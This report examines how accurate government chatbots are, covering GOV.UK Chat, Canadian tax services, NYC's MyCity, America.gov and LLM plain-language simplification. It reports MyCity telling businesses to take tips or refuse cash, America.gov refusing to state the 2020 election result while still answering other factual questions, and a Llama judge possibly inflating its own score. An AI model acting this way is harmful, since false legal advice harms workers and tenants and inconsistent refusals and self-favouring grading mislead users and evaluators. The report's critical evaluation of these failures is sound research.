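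Some facts can support several claims, for instance when an answer spells out a rule in detail, but people who checked samples of the split texts rarely found overlapping claims. The other explanation is that the Llama model marked claims as supported because they sounded right, even though they weren't in the reference. The human check also counts against this, since it found only minor disagreement with the model's verdicts. However, it covered just 100 outputs from various stages of the process, and the Llama model being too lenient is still the more likely explanation. For Gemini 3 Flash, with 5.4 extra claims, the same calculation requires only about 12 facts per reference, which is plausible. The scores are therefore least trustworthy for the models that make the most claims.

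Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came third, ahead of several much larger models. It also judged its own answers, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that a bias in its own favour may have raised its score.

The references have faults as well. One of the published samples answers an imagined employer, aged under 18, who cannot afford to pay an employee's tax refund and asks the tax authority for help. It promises the money within three weeks but warns employers who give their bank details that they may wait "up to 10 days", although that is less than three weeks. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, so most references went into the benchmark without a human check. A model that states the correct rule loses points when the reference is wrong or gov.uk has changed since the researchers copied it.

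The models had no access to gov.uk during the test. They received the question, a description of the person asking and an instruction to follow UK government advice, and answered from what they had learned in training. The results therefore describe general-purpose chatbots without a search function, and do not show how the same models would perform if they were given the relevant passages, as in GOV.UK Chat.

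### What "accurate" meant in the GOV.UK Chat pilots

The Government Digital Service tested its chatbot with real users in two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. The accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, which the developers attribute to their own work and to better language models.

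Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers. They rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service explains that an "inaccurate" answer often covers some parts of the question but not others. The answer on rental income that Which? criticised for leaving out the landlord's choice would probably count as inaccurate by this rule, although what it included was correct.

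This makes 90% a stricter figure than it first appears, but also harder to interpret, because the remaining 10% includes both false statements and omissions. The engineers list factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria. A percentage for each would be more useful to the public than a single combined one.

In the app pilot, the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, 100 such questions would lead to:

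| Outcome | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 79 |
| Inaccurate or incomplete answer | 9 |
| No answer | 12 |

About one person in five would therefore not get what they needed, and slightly under half of those would receive a faulty answer. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), performance stayed the same after the soft launch. At that rate, the 15,000 questions asked in the first weeks would have led to up to about 1,300 faulty answers.

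The Government Digital Service also reports that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but it does not give their scores. It reports that in a survey with 45 responses, 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. However, people who ask about a rule because they do not know it would struggle to notice a wrong answer.

### How certain the 90% is

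Even perfect marking gives only an estimate, because the testers mark a sample. Another sample from the same users would contain different questions and give a slightly different percentage. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this variation is likely to be. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a large sample, the usual formula is:

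*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of accurate answers and *n* is the number of answers marked. The Government Digital Service reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions in the app study, but it does not say whether the 90% comes from them. If so, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,338) = 0.016, and the true rate would probably lie between 88.4% and 91.6%.

If both figures come from samples of about 1,338 questions, the rise from 76% to 90% is far too large to be due to chance. Scores for single subjects are less certain. If 100 of the 1,338 questions concerned visas and the chatbot answered 90 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 96%. A chatbot that scores 90% overall could therefore still get about one answer in six wrong in a particular subject.

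The formula treats every question as independent, but the app users asked roughly four questions each, perhaps often on the same subject. Answers to related questions tend to be right or wrong together, which would make the real uncertainty larger than 1.6 points.

A larger sample does not correct errors in marking. If 10% of the answers are faulty and the markers overlook half of these, they will report an accuracy of 95%, and marking ten times as many answers will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. The choice of users also affects the measured accuracy. The app pilot recruited people through Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, and they may well ask clearer questions than the average caller to a benefits office.

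### Human advisers and chatbots in Canada

People who answer citizens' questions for a living also make mistakes, so a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten may be less bad than it sounds. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives figures for such mistakes at the country's tax agency. Between February and May 2025, auditors posing as ordinary callers made 167 calls to the agency with general questions. They also reviewed 153 recordings of real calls.

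| Subject | Accurate, test calls | Complete, test calls | Accurate, general questions in recorded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% |

Only about one call in five to the agency is a general enquiry, so each percentage in the last column is probably based on about ten calls. Even so, the same workforce did much better on real callers' questions than on the auditors', possibly because the auditors chose harder ones. A score on one set of questions would be a misleading guide to performance on the other, for chatbots as well as for staff.

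Many calls concern the caller's own account, such as the status of an application. In the recordings, staff accurately answered 93% of account questions about individual taxes and 98% of those about benefits, doing better than on general questions. For business taxes, they were less accurate on account questions (71%) than on general ones (80%). A chatbot that has access only to public web pages cannot answer account questions.

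The agency itself had reported accuracy and quality rates of over 87% since 2019. The auditors examined 51 of its internal evaluations and found that the evaluators had missed errors and especially omissions. For business taxes, the agency had rated every call in the sample as accurate and complete. The auditors found 90% of those calls accurate but only 50% complete. One evaluator passed a whole call after checking a single response, although the other responses were wrong. People who mark a chatbot's answers can also miss omissions easily unless they start from a list of what the answer should contain.

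The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, and to public AI tools. Charlie answered two correctly and the public tools five. News reports have treated this as a victory for the newer technology, but six questions can't establish much. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, which allows for the fact that a small sample can easily produce an extreme result:

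(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The confidence interval for five out of six runs from 44% to 97%, and the one for two out of six runs from 10% to 70%, so they overlap widely. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the agency's own figures as 70% for Charlie and about 90% for a version that had not yet been released. The auditors' result of two out of six is just compatible with the agency's 70%, which is the upper limit of its interval.

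Charlie selected its answers from prepared scripts instead of writing its own, according to CFJC Today, a Canadian news site, which also reports that the agency has since replaced it with a generative chatbot. Charlie's result is therefore little guide to the accuracy of systems such as GOV.UK Chat.

A closer counterpart is AI Answers, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and downloads Canadian government pages when someone asks a question. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) tested it with visitors to government websites:

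| Trial | Questions asked | Answers evaluated | Accurate | Fully correct and useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 800 | 94% | 66% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 994 | 95% | 80.5% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 1,155 | 96.7% | not reported |

In the second trial, 95% of answers were accurate but only 80.5% were fully correct and useful. The British figure of 90% requires an answer to meet every standard, so it may be more comparable to the 80.5% than to the 95%. These data cannot show that the Canadian chatbot was better, even though its headline percentage is higher.

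Experts from the responsible departments helped mark the answers. In the third trial, a program marked 174 of the answers. Follow-up questions in the same session produced slightly more errors than first questions. Tests such as CitizenQuery-UK don't measure this difference, because every question is asked on its own.

Comparing the 95% for AI Answers with the 17% for staff on individual taxes would be equally misleading, because the questions and the markers were different. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both and have experts mark the answers without knowing who or what had written them. It would also have to count the people who get no answer. In the 2024–25 financial year, callers waited an average of 31 minutes for an agent, and the telephone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact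 centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) reports that the agency increased the centres' capacity in autumn 2025, so conditions may have improved since.

### Newer models with web search

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten newer models in a more realistic setting, with access to a search engine. Their benchmark, from September 2026, has 4,097 multiple-choice questions about 576 official web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. A language model wrote the questions, and two experts checked every one against its page. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scores only if it selects all the correct options and no others.

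The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78.3% right (±1.3 points), and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.9%. On a sample of 150 questions, five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3%. The human result shows that the answers can be found, but not how well a hurried caller or a telephone agent would do.

Three of the models also appear in CitizenQuery-UK, and their order is reversed:

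| Model | CitizenQuery-UK, mean score without examples | CIVI, share of questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 62.4% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 68.5% |

The two tests differ in country, format and access to search, so no single cause explains the reversal. They also differ in scoring. CIVI gives no credit for an answer that includes the right rule among several wrong ones, whereas CitizenQuery-UK gives it partial credit. Claude Haiku was the most verbose model in the British test, so CIVI's stricter scoring could lower its score the most. An authority that chooses a model by its rank in either test could choose the wrong one.

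The models were least accurate on local questions, averaging 56.7%, compared with 62.6% on questions about states and provinces and 65.6% on federal ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because the training text contains few local pages. Access to a search engine did not always help. Some models seldom used it, including Gemini 3 Flash, which searched for only 13.5% of the questions. DeepSeek V3.2 searched for nearly all of them but got only 51.1% right.

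To find the cause of the errors, the researchers gave the models the correct page and checked whether they could then answer. They attribute 72.1% of all failures to retrieval problems, such as not searching or not finding the right page, rather than to gaps in what the models had learned. This suggests that better search could improve a government chatbot more than a better-informed model would, although a chatbot confined to one official site has less to search.

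A benchmark that asks each question once also misses changes from day to day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a smaller test in which staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate throughout, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The test has too few questions to provide a general error rate, but it shows that a correct answer one day does not guarantee a correct one the next.

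*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) reports an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade in which Google's AI summary gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online. The department gives the correct fees as £124 and £100 since 1 February 2026. Those are the fees for incorporating a company, but not every charity is a company. To answer completely, an AI system would also have to ask what legal form the charity will take. Qwen3 failed to ask about this when the Open Data Institute tested it with a small charity's tax question.

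## What went wrong in public use: New York's MyCity and America.gov

New York City ran a chatbot for business owners from October 2023 until early 2026. Journalists found that some of its answers would have led owners to break the law. America.gov, the US federal government's chatbot, opened on 29 September 2026, and its answers about the 2020 presidential election began to change that day. In both cases outsiders found the faults by asking questions, so the evidence is a collection of individual answers and can't be used to calculate an error rate.

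### Wrong answers about tips, cash and tenants

The New York chatbot was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services, and ran on Microsoft's AI service. THE CITY (2024), a local newsroom, quotes the launch announcement, which promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". GOV.UK Chat can use about 50 times as many pages.

The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, and THE CITY tested the chatbot by asking about the everyday obligations of employers, shops and landlords and comparing the answers with the law. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published on 29 March 2024, described the information as often incomplete and at worst "dangerously inaccurate". The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) looks back at the main errors. The table compares them with the law as it stood in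 spring 2024.

| Subject | What the chatbot answered | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' tips | Employers may take a cut | New York's Labor Law (section 196-d) forbids employers to take any part of them |
| Cash | A business may refuse it | A city law of 2020 obliges shops and restaurants to accept it, with exceptions such as online orders |
| Tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy | Landlords may discriminate against them | The city's Human Rights Law generally forbids landlords to reject tenants because of the source of their income |
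| Minimum wage | No correct figure | $16 an hour in the city since 1 January 2024 |

Reporters looking for weak points will find more errors than an average user, so these answers can't show how often the chatbot was wrong. But the errors concerned basic rules that many businesses have to follow, and they persisted. TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law* reports that Reuters got the same wrong answer about cash several days after the investigation appeared.

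A model could give a wrong answer about tips even when supplied with a correct official text. In 2024, a New York City restaurant could pay a waiter $10.65 an hour and count $5.35 of the waiter's tips towards the $16 minimum, but the waiter still kept all the tips. A passage about this arrangement would say that employers may count tips towards wages, and a semantic search would probably rank it high for the question "Can I take some of my workers' tips?" A model that confused counting tips with keeping them would answer yes and link to an accurate page. MyCity's error may have arisen this way, or the model may have had no relevant passage at all.

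The minimum wage is a different problem because the correct answer had changed. It was $15 when the city launched the chatbot in October 2023, but that figure was out of date less than three months later. A model that relied on older training text or an outdated page would still have answered $15.

In most of these cases, someone other than the person who asked would lose money. Suppose a café owner believed the answer about tips and took 10% from six waiters who each earned $100 in tips a day. Over 300 working days, the waiters would lose $18,000 without ever having used the chatbot. The owner would have little reason to question profitable advice, at least until a worker made a legal claim. Tenants with vouchers and customers without bank cards would be in the same position as the waiters. A survey of the chatbot's users would therefore miss much of the harm.

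### The city's defence and the end of the chatbot

The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged its problems but argued that it needed real-world use to improve, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports. He promised that the city would identify and fix the problems and end up with "the best chatbot system on the globe".

This defence has some merit. Developers cannot foresee everything the public will ask, as the British pilots showed, and New York improved some of its chatbot's answers. The Canadian tax agency's telephone staff also made frequent mistakes, so it is unfair to compare a chatbot with perfect advice. Many small businesses cannot afford to ask a lawyer about every rule, and a chatbot that was usually right might have been more useful to them than 2,000 web pages they had no time to search.

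However, real-world use improves a chatbot only if someone notices its errors, and a shop owner who reads that shops may refuse cash has no reason to suspect a mistake. In New York, journalists were the first to document the false answers. The British developers had experts mark answers before the official launch, but New York tested its chatbot on a public website and advertised the information as trusted. NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University's engineering school, called the city's decision "reckless and irresponsible" because it was releasing unproven software without oversight.

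The city then strengthened its warnings. The page told users to check every answer through the links provided or on the MyCity Business website, and not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. This warning conflicts with the purpose of the service, because someone who asks whether an employer may keep tips is asking a legal question and needs to rely on the answer. Andrew Rigie, director of the NYC Hospitality Alliance, a trade group, praised the city for trying to help businesses with AI, but told reporters that having to ask a lawyer whether an answer is correct "defeats the purpose".

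Administrators also appeared to limit the questions that the chatbot would answer. By January 2026, visitors were told to "ask an NYC government question only" and had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. Such a restriction can stop a chatbot from giving recipes or medical advice, but it would not have prevented the errors about tips, cash or vouchers, which concern rules that the city's businesses and landlords must follow.

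The chatbot outlasted the Adams administration by only a few weeks. A member of new mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had read the journalists' reports and suggested that the city could save money on the chatbot. In January 2026, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup, building the foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of running it was unclear.

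Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the $12 billion budget gap that Mayor Mamdani wanted to close, and he conceded that such a sum would not be enough. Judging whether the MyCity chatbot was poor value also requires knowing how many of its answers were right. Each correct answer would have cost about $5 if it had given 100,000 of them, but $100 if it had given 5,000.

By 4 February 2026, more than 22 months after the first report of false answers, the city had taken the chatbot down. It posted a notice on the chatbot's page that the "beta test has ended" and directed visitors to its main website. Business owners who had received false answers during those months would not have learned from the notice that the answers were wrong.

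### America.gov and the 2020 election

America.gov is a much larger project that covers federal services. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources. People can ask about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, by voice if they like, and can upload PDF files. The site's slogan, quoted in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026), is that it turns "29,000 websites into one". Sources and websites are very different units, because a single website can have thousands of pages, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much text the chatbot can search.

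Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of the rental company Airbnb, led the development of America.gov. Legum (2026) explains in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the site uses two families of language models, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, and for now is not connected to the agencies' own services. It can therefore explain how to renew a document but cannot renew it.

President Donald Trump presented America.gov on 29 September 2026. Reporters immediately asked it about subjects where Trump disputes the official record, above all the 2020 election, which he lost to Joe Biden and falsely claims to have won. The Associated Press (AP) tested the site during the launch (Weissert, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, 2026). The news agency AFP asked it about election fraud on two consecutive days (AFP article in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls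 back from debunking Trump*, 2026). *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) gives the results that several of Lotz's colleagues at the news site Axios got.

| Date and time | Who asked | Subject | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, around the launch | AP | The 2020 election | Official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking | AP | The same | No answer to "political questions" |
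| 29 September | AFP | Widespread fraud in 2020 | No fraud on a scale that changed the outcome |
| 30 September | AFP | The same question | No commentary on past elections |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | Who won in 2020 | No political commentary, "including election results" |
| 30 September | A colleague in Arkansas | Who won in 2020 | Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 |
| 30 September, when the article appeared | Lotz | Who won in 2020 | Biden |

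The chatbot also refused to answer questions on subjects other than the election. On the first day, it would not tell AP whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. On the second, it would not answer Lotz's questions about the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 or former president Barack Obama's birthplace. But it still corrected Trump on other subjects. When AFP asked on 30 September whether inflation under Biden had been the worst ever, the chatbot plainly said no and cited the official price index.

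The chatbot applied its rule against discussing politics inconsistently. In one refusal, it said that it answers only questions about government services and official information. The result of a presidential election is official information, and so is the inflation rate, which it continued to give. Declining to discuss politics is defensible for a service meant to help people with benefits and passports, and few people would have objected if the developers had announced the rule in advance and applied it only to opinions.

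The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that America.gov's early answers were generally based on evidence and backed by government records, even where they contradicted the president and the administration. This suggests that official sources determined the answers on these subjects.

### Possible causes of the changing answers

The same question received different answers within hours, but the observations do not show who or what caused the difference. Some headlines go further. *Fortune* ran the AP report under a headline saying that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, and Legum wrote in his subtitle that it "was censored". The AP text describes only the change, and AFP states that it was unclear whether the administration had altered any settings.

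David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal government's personnel agency, offered Lotz some harmless explanations. If developers tell a model to avoid political commentary, a question about an election result may be so borderline that the model answers or refuses at random. What counts as political commentary may also differ between Gemini and Grok. Finally, according to America.gov, the site may store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours, so one refusal can reach many people.

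Lotz received three refusals that morning, and an editor in New Jersey who asked the same questions was also refused. Whether these count as six refusals or three depends on whether the editor received stored copies of the answers Lotz had seen. If the model refused such questions half the time, six separate refusals in a row would occur by chance only once in 64 attempts, which would make a deliberate change look likely. Three in a row would occur once in eight attempts, which is unremarkable. This calculation also assumes that each refusal is independent of the others, whereas questions about related subjects probably tend to get the same treatment.

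Other observations are more consistent with a deliberate change. The refusals began during the launch event and affected several subjects that were embarrassing to the president. They repeatedly mentioned political questions or political commentary, which suggests that the developers had written an instruction or a filter on the subject. It may have existed from the beginning or been added on the first day. The original answers returned on the second afternoon, which could be chance, or someone could have reversed the change. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, said that the variation could be a matter of probability, but that the restrictions could also be steering answers towards what the president or the party wants.

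A dated record of the chatbot's instructions, models and sources would settle the matter. The federal General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the restrictions. The White House replied only that it would continue to update the site to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The chatbot declined to disclose its instructions, and a language model's account of its own instructions would not be reliable evidence anyway. Britain's transparency record for GOV.UK Chat at least names the model and describes the filters, although it would not show a change made on a particular afternoon.

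### Health questions and disputed official sources

On the day of the launch, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, ran a small test of this claim in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026). She asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects, and it got some right and some wrong.

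A physician can recognise a misleading medical answer that most users would accept, so the test is useful for finding errors, but less so for measuring how common they are. One person chose the questions and judged the answers, and several of the subjects are controversial. Even with 37 randomly selected questions, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 16 percentage points in either direction if half of the answers were right.

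Health also raises the problem of what counts as a correct answer. America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", and Gounder points out that its health answers cite agencies under Kennedy's control. One of them is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, which changed its web page on vaccines and autism in November 2025. Larson (2025), a toxicologist who formally asked the government to correct the page, quotes the new text, in which the CDC says the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not based on evidence, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

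*A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025), from the health policy organisation KFF, calls this assertion false and notes that scientists have agreed for decades that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC's sentence sets a standard that no study can meet. Researchers who compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children can conclude that any difference in autism rates is smaller than a certain amount. Larger studies reduce that amount, but never to zero. By the CDC's standard, nobody could state that a medicine does not cause a particular illness.

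A chatbot that repeated the CDC's sentence would give a grounded answer and pass the British check for factual accuracy, but a physician would mark the answer wrong. KFF found that 63% of American adults had already come across a stronger claim, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella had been proven to cause autism.

Official sources can contradict each other too. When AP asked America.gov about the Pentagon, the answer called it the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order in 2025 to rebrand the department as the Department of War. An instruction to use only official sources does not settle which of two official names a model should give. America.gov handled a similar conflict better in its answer on climate change, which Trump has called a hoax. It attributed its statement to "federal climate-science pages", so readers could see whose view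 they were getting.

### Five kinds of chatbot error

The failures of MyCity, America.gov and GOV.UK Chat fall into five groups. The groups differ in what a checker has to compare the answer with and in whether a groundedness test would catch the error.

| Kind of error | Example | What reveals it | Would a groundedness test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of law | MyCity: businesses may refuse cash | Comparing the answer with the law | Usually, unless the official page is also wrong |
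| Correct passage, wrong conclusion | GOV.UK Chat: a plain "No" about repaying a heating payment, although the answer itself mentions an income threshold | Applying the rule to the person's case | Sometimes, if the test examines the reasoning |
| Omission | GOV.UK Chat: no mention of the choice that landlords must make between an allowance and actual expenses | Comparing the answer with a list of everything it should contain | No |
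| Faithful repetition of a disputed official source | An answer that repeats the CDC's sentence on vaccines and autism | Comparing the source with independent evidence | No |
| Unannounced change | America.gov: an election result on one day, a refusal on the next | Asking the same question again and keeping the answers | No |

The CDC example is hypothetical, but testers observed the other four. One answer can also contain several errors. MyCity's advice on tips was a false statement of law, and if the model misread a passage on counting tips towards wages, the advice was also a wrong conclusion from a correct passage.

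Errors that come from a disputed source are the hardest for a chatbot's operator to correct, because the operator rarely controls what a health agency publishes on its website. The operator could have the chatbot attribute the claim to the agency by name or decline to answer. The operator could also add independent sources, but then the chatbot would no longer rely only on official ones, and someone would have to decide which outside experts to trust.

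Unannounced changes to a chatbot's answers can be improvements. New York changed MyCity's answers to correct them, and every operator has to update answers when rules change. The harm arises when users cannot find out that an answer has changed. An official web page usually carries the date of its last update, and archives often keep earlier versions. A chatbot's answer may exist only on the screen of the person who asked, and someone who asks again a day later and gets a different answer cannot tell which one reflects the current rule.

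This will matter more once people can act on the answers within the same service. From early 2027, America.gov is due to let users complete forms, applications and renewals, including enrolment in Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Medicare has enrolment periods, and people who miss theirs can face higher premiums for years. Suppose a woman reads in the chat that she can wait until she retires to enrol, then gets a different answer when she returns. Unless she or the government has saved the conversation, she will find it hard to show why she waited.

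## What is lost or changed when a model simplifies an official text

When staff use a language model to simplify a web page, they can compare the result with the source text to see what is missing, new or different, whereas a chatbot's answer rarely has a single original to check against. Since 2023, several research groups have compared simplified texts with their sources by hand and classified the errors. Most of them tested models that are now outdated, so their results are a better guide to the kinds of error than to current error rates.

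### Instructions, examples and further training

The easiest way to make a model simplify a text is to give it a prompt, a written instruction that accompanies the text. A prompt can be a single sentence or a set of rules. At the *1st Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Easy and Plain Language* (2025), two translation researchers from Mainz ran a session on prompts that state a role, a goal and the context.

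In *Kann ChatGPT komplexe wissenschaftsjournalistische Texte verständlich machen?*, Hohenwalde, Wahl and Lehmkuhl (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo five successive prompts for each of 20 German science news articles. The model first named the author's aims and the most important statements. It then rewrote the article under rules for the whole text, for sentences and for words, and finally polished the style. The rules came from DIN 8581-1, the German standard for plain language. One limited sentences to 15 words, and another forbade negatives, so "You have not yet sent us the details" would become "Please send us the missing details".

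Each later prompt repeated the list of important statements to keep the model from dropping them. The researchers still found an average of 8.65 errors per article, including 7.4 errors of meaning, and important content was often missing. They add that many errors involved fine points of language and may not have misled anyone.

A prompt can also include examples, usually a few original texts with their professional simplifications. In *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026), examples that resembled the new text helped a model find difficult terms and choose how to replace them. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Spanish Easy-to-Read Text Generation* (2025), Plaza, Araujo and colleagues tested three small models on municipal news and saw no such benefit. When they added three similar examples to a prompt that summarised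 Spain's Easy Language standard, the smallest model's score for similarity to the experts' versions fell from 0.77 to 0.70, and the other two models also did slightly worse. Ayesh and colleagues reduced errors in the same kind of text, but they changed the instructions and the model in addition to adding examples.

Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on pairs of original texts and professional simplifications. For each pair, a program calculates the probability that the model gives to each token of the professional version. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that version more probable.

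Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. Ledoyen, Dias and colleagues, in *Inclusive Easy-to-Read Text Generation for Individuals with Cognitive Impairments*, used a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction:

new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

Here *W* is one of the model's tables of weights. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is as large as *W*, but the developers train only the 131,072 numbers in *B* and *A*, 0.8% of the number in *W*.

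Good pairs of original and simplified texts are harder to obtain than computing power. Ledoyen and colleagues built their French dataset, ETR-fr, from 523 pairs of pages in eleven children's books. Each pair matches an original page with an easy-to-read (FALC) version about half as long. A model trained on such pairs also learns to cut as much as the professional writers did. Cutting half the text does little harm to a chapter of Jules Verne, but few benefit notices could safely lose that much content.

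The researchers then tested their models on 33 paragraphs from French election programmes. Human writers had shortened the same paragraphs by an average of 29%. A small French model shortened them by 35% and one based on Mistral by 8%, while one based on Llama 2 made them 9% longer. Training the models on one kind of text therefore gave little control over what they did with another.

### Twenty German web texts in 2023

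Deilen, Hernández Garrido and colleagues (2023), in *Using ChatGPT as a CAT tool in Easy Language translation*, were among the first to test a general chatbot on official texts. They took 20 texts of 179 to 672 words from the websites of three German authorities, on subjects including lost property, parental leave and criminal record certificates. In April 2023, they had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, translate each text into Easy Language using two strategies. Two people independently compared every result with its source text.

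| | Whole-text strategy | Step-by-step strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Translate into Easy Language, then make the text easier, twice | Leave out what is unimportant, then use simple sentences, then explain difficult words |
| Length compared with the source texts | 30% | 67% |
| Texts with at least one error | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Of the 40 results, 25 contained an error. A single wrong detail or missing piece of crucial information was enough for a text to count as having an error, and most of the content in these texts was correct.

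One error changed who could apply. In the source text, the legal representative of a person under 18 was "also" authorised to apply, but in the whole-text version "only" a legal representative could do so. A 17-year-old entitled to apply alone would have waited for a parent, and nothing in the sentence would have looked wrong.

The step-by-step strategy produced fewer errors partly because it simplified less. In a text on parental allowance, it left unchanged a long sentence granting two extra months if the other parent reduced or stopped work. In the whole-text version, parents get a bonus if they take turns looking after the baby. This is much easier to read, but it omits the two months and replaces the condition about work with a vaguer one. By the study's readability benchmark, four of the whole-text results qualified as Easy Language and none of the step-by-step ones did.

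### Error counts for German plain language

The same research group later examined the errors more closely, this time in health articles. *Evaluation of Machine Translation Errors in German Plain Language Texts*, by Ahrens, Deilen and colleagues, compared ChatGPT, now with GPT-4o, with a model from the German company SUMM AI. The researchers asked ChatGPT to define plain language, then gave it the text and the role of an expert. The SUMM AI model was fine-tuned on health articles and their professional plain-language versions.

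Deilen, Hernández Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intralingual Machine Translation Quality*, compared ChatGPT and three SUMM AI models, two of them fine-tuned for health. Each system simplified the same 30 articles from a German health magazine. Trained student assistants found 2,852 accuracy errors in the 120 simplified texts, or about 24 per text.

| Error of accuracy | Number | Share |
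|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning or invented content | 1,909 | 67% |
| Missing relevant information | 743 | 26% |
| Missing explanation that readers needed | 109 | 4% |
| Wrong explanation | 91 | 3% |

ChatGPT made 40.9 errors of accuracy per 1,000 tokens, five times as many as the best fine-tuned model, which made 8.0. However, ChatGPT's simplified texts were only a third as long as that model's, so the difference per article was smaller, at about 18 errors against 11. Ahrens and colleagues counted 33.5 hallucinations per 10,000 words for ChatGPT and 11.7 for the SUMM AI model, but at the average length of each system's texts, both rates equal 1.4 per article.

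ChatGPT's additional errors must therefore have been of other kinds, and many were probably omissions. It left items out of lists 55 times, while the three SUMM AI models together did so twice. For example, one article named four painkillers, but the simplified version named three. The researchers warn that such gaps are easier to spot in a short text, so the annotators may have missed some in the longer versions.

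These results do not prove that fine-tuned models are generally safer. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) cites medical studies in which large general-purpose models matched or outperformed specialised ones. A prompt that asked ChatGPT to keep every condition might have narrowed the gap. The ChatGPT texts date from late 2024, and nobody has repeated the full count with models from late 2026.

In the German work, the fine-tuned models covered the beginning of an article in more detail than the end, where they omitted or condensed information without any apparent pattern. SUMM AI confirmed that it had set no length limit. This matters particularly for official letters, which often put the contact details and the deadline for objections at the end. Deilen and colleagues also name negation as a recurrent source of errors. A lost "not" can reverse a rule, yet the guidelines for Easy Language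 and many prompts include an instruction to avoid negatives.

### Official texts and automatic scores

Seeger (2026), in *ChatGPT und Leichte Sprache im Französischen*, used a one-sentence prompt to test ChatGPT 4.0 on seven texts from French authorities. The texts, five from the foreign ministry and two from the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, covered subjects such as driving licences and legal aid. All seven already had a certified FALC version, which people with intellectual disabilities had to approve.

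Five of the seven machine versions contained no errors, but all seven lacked information and explanations. The originals averaged 1,211 tokens, the certified versions 895 and ChatGPT's versions 427. In 2023, Deilen and colleagues counted a text as incorrect if crucial information was missing. The French results might have looked much worse under that rule.

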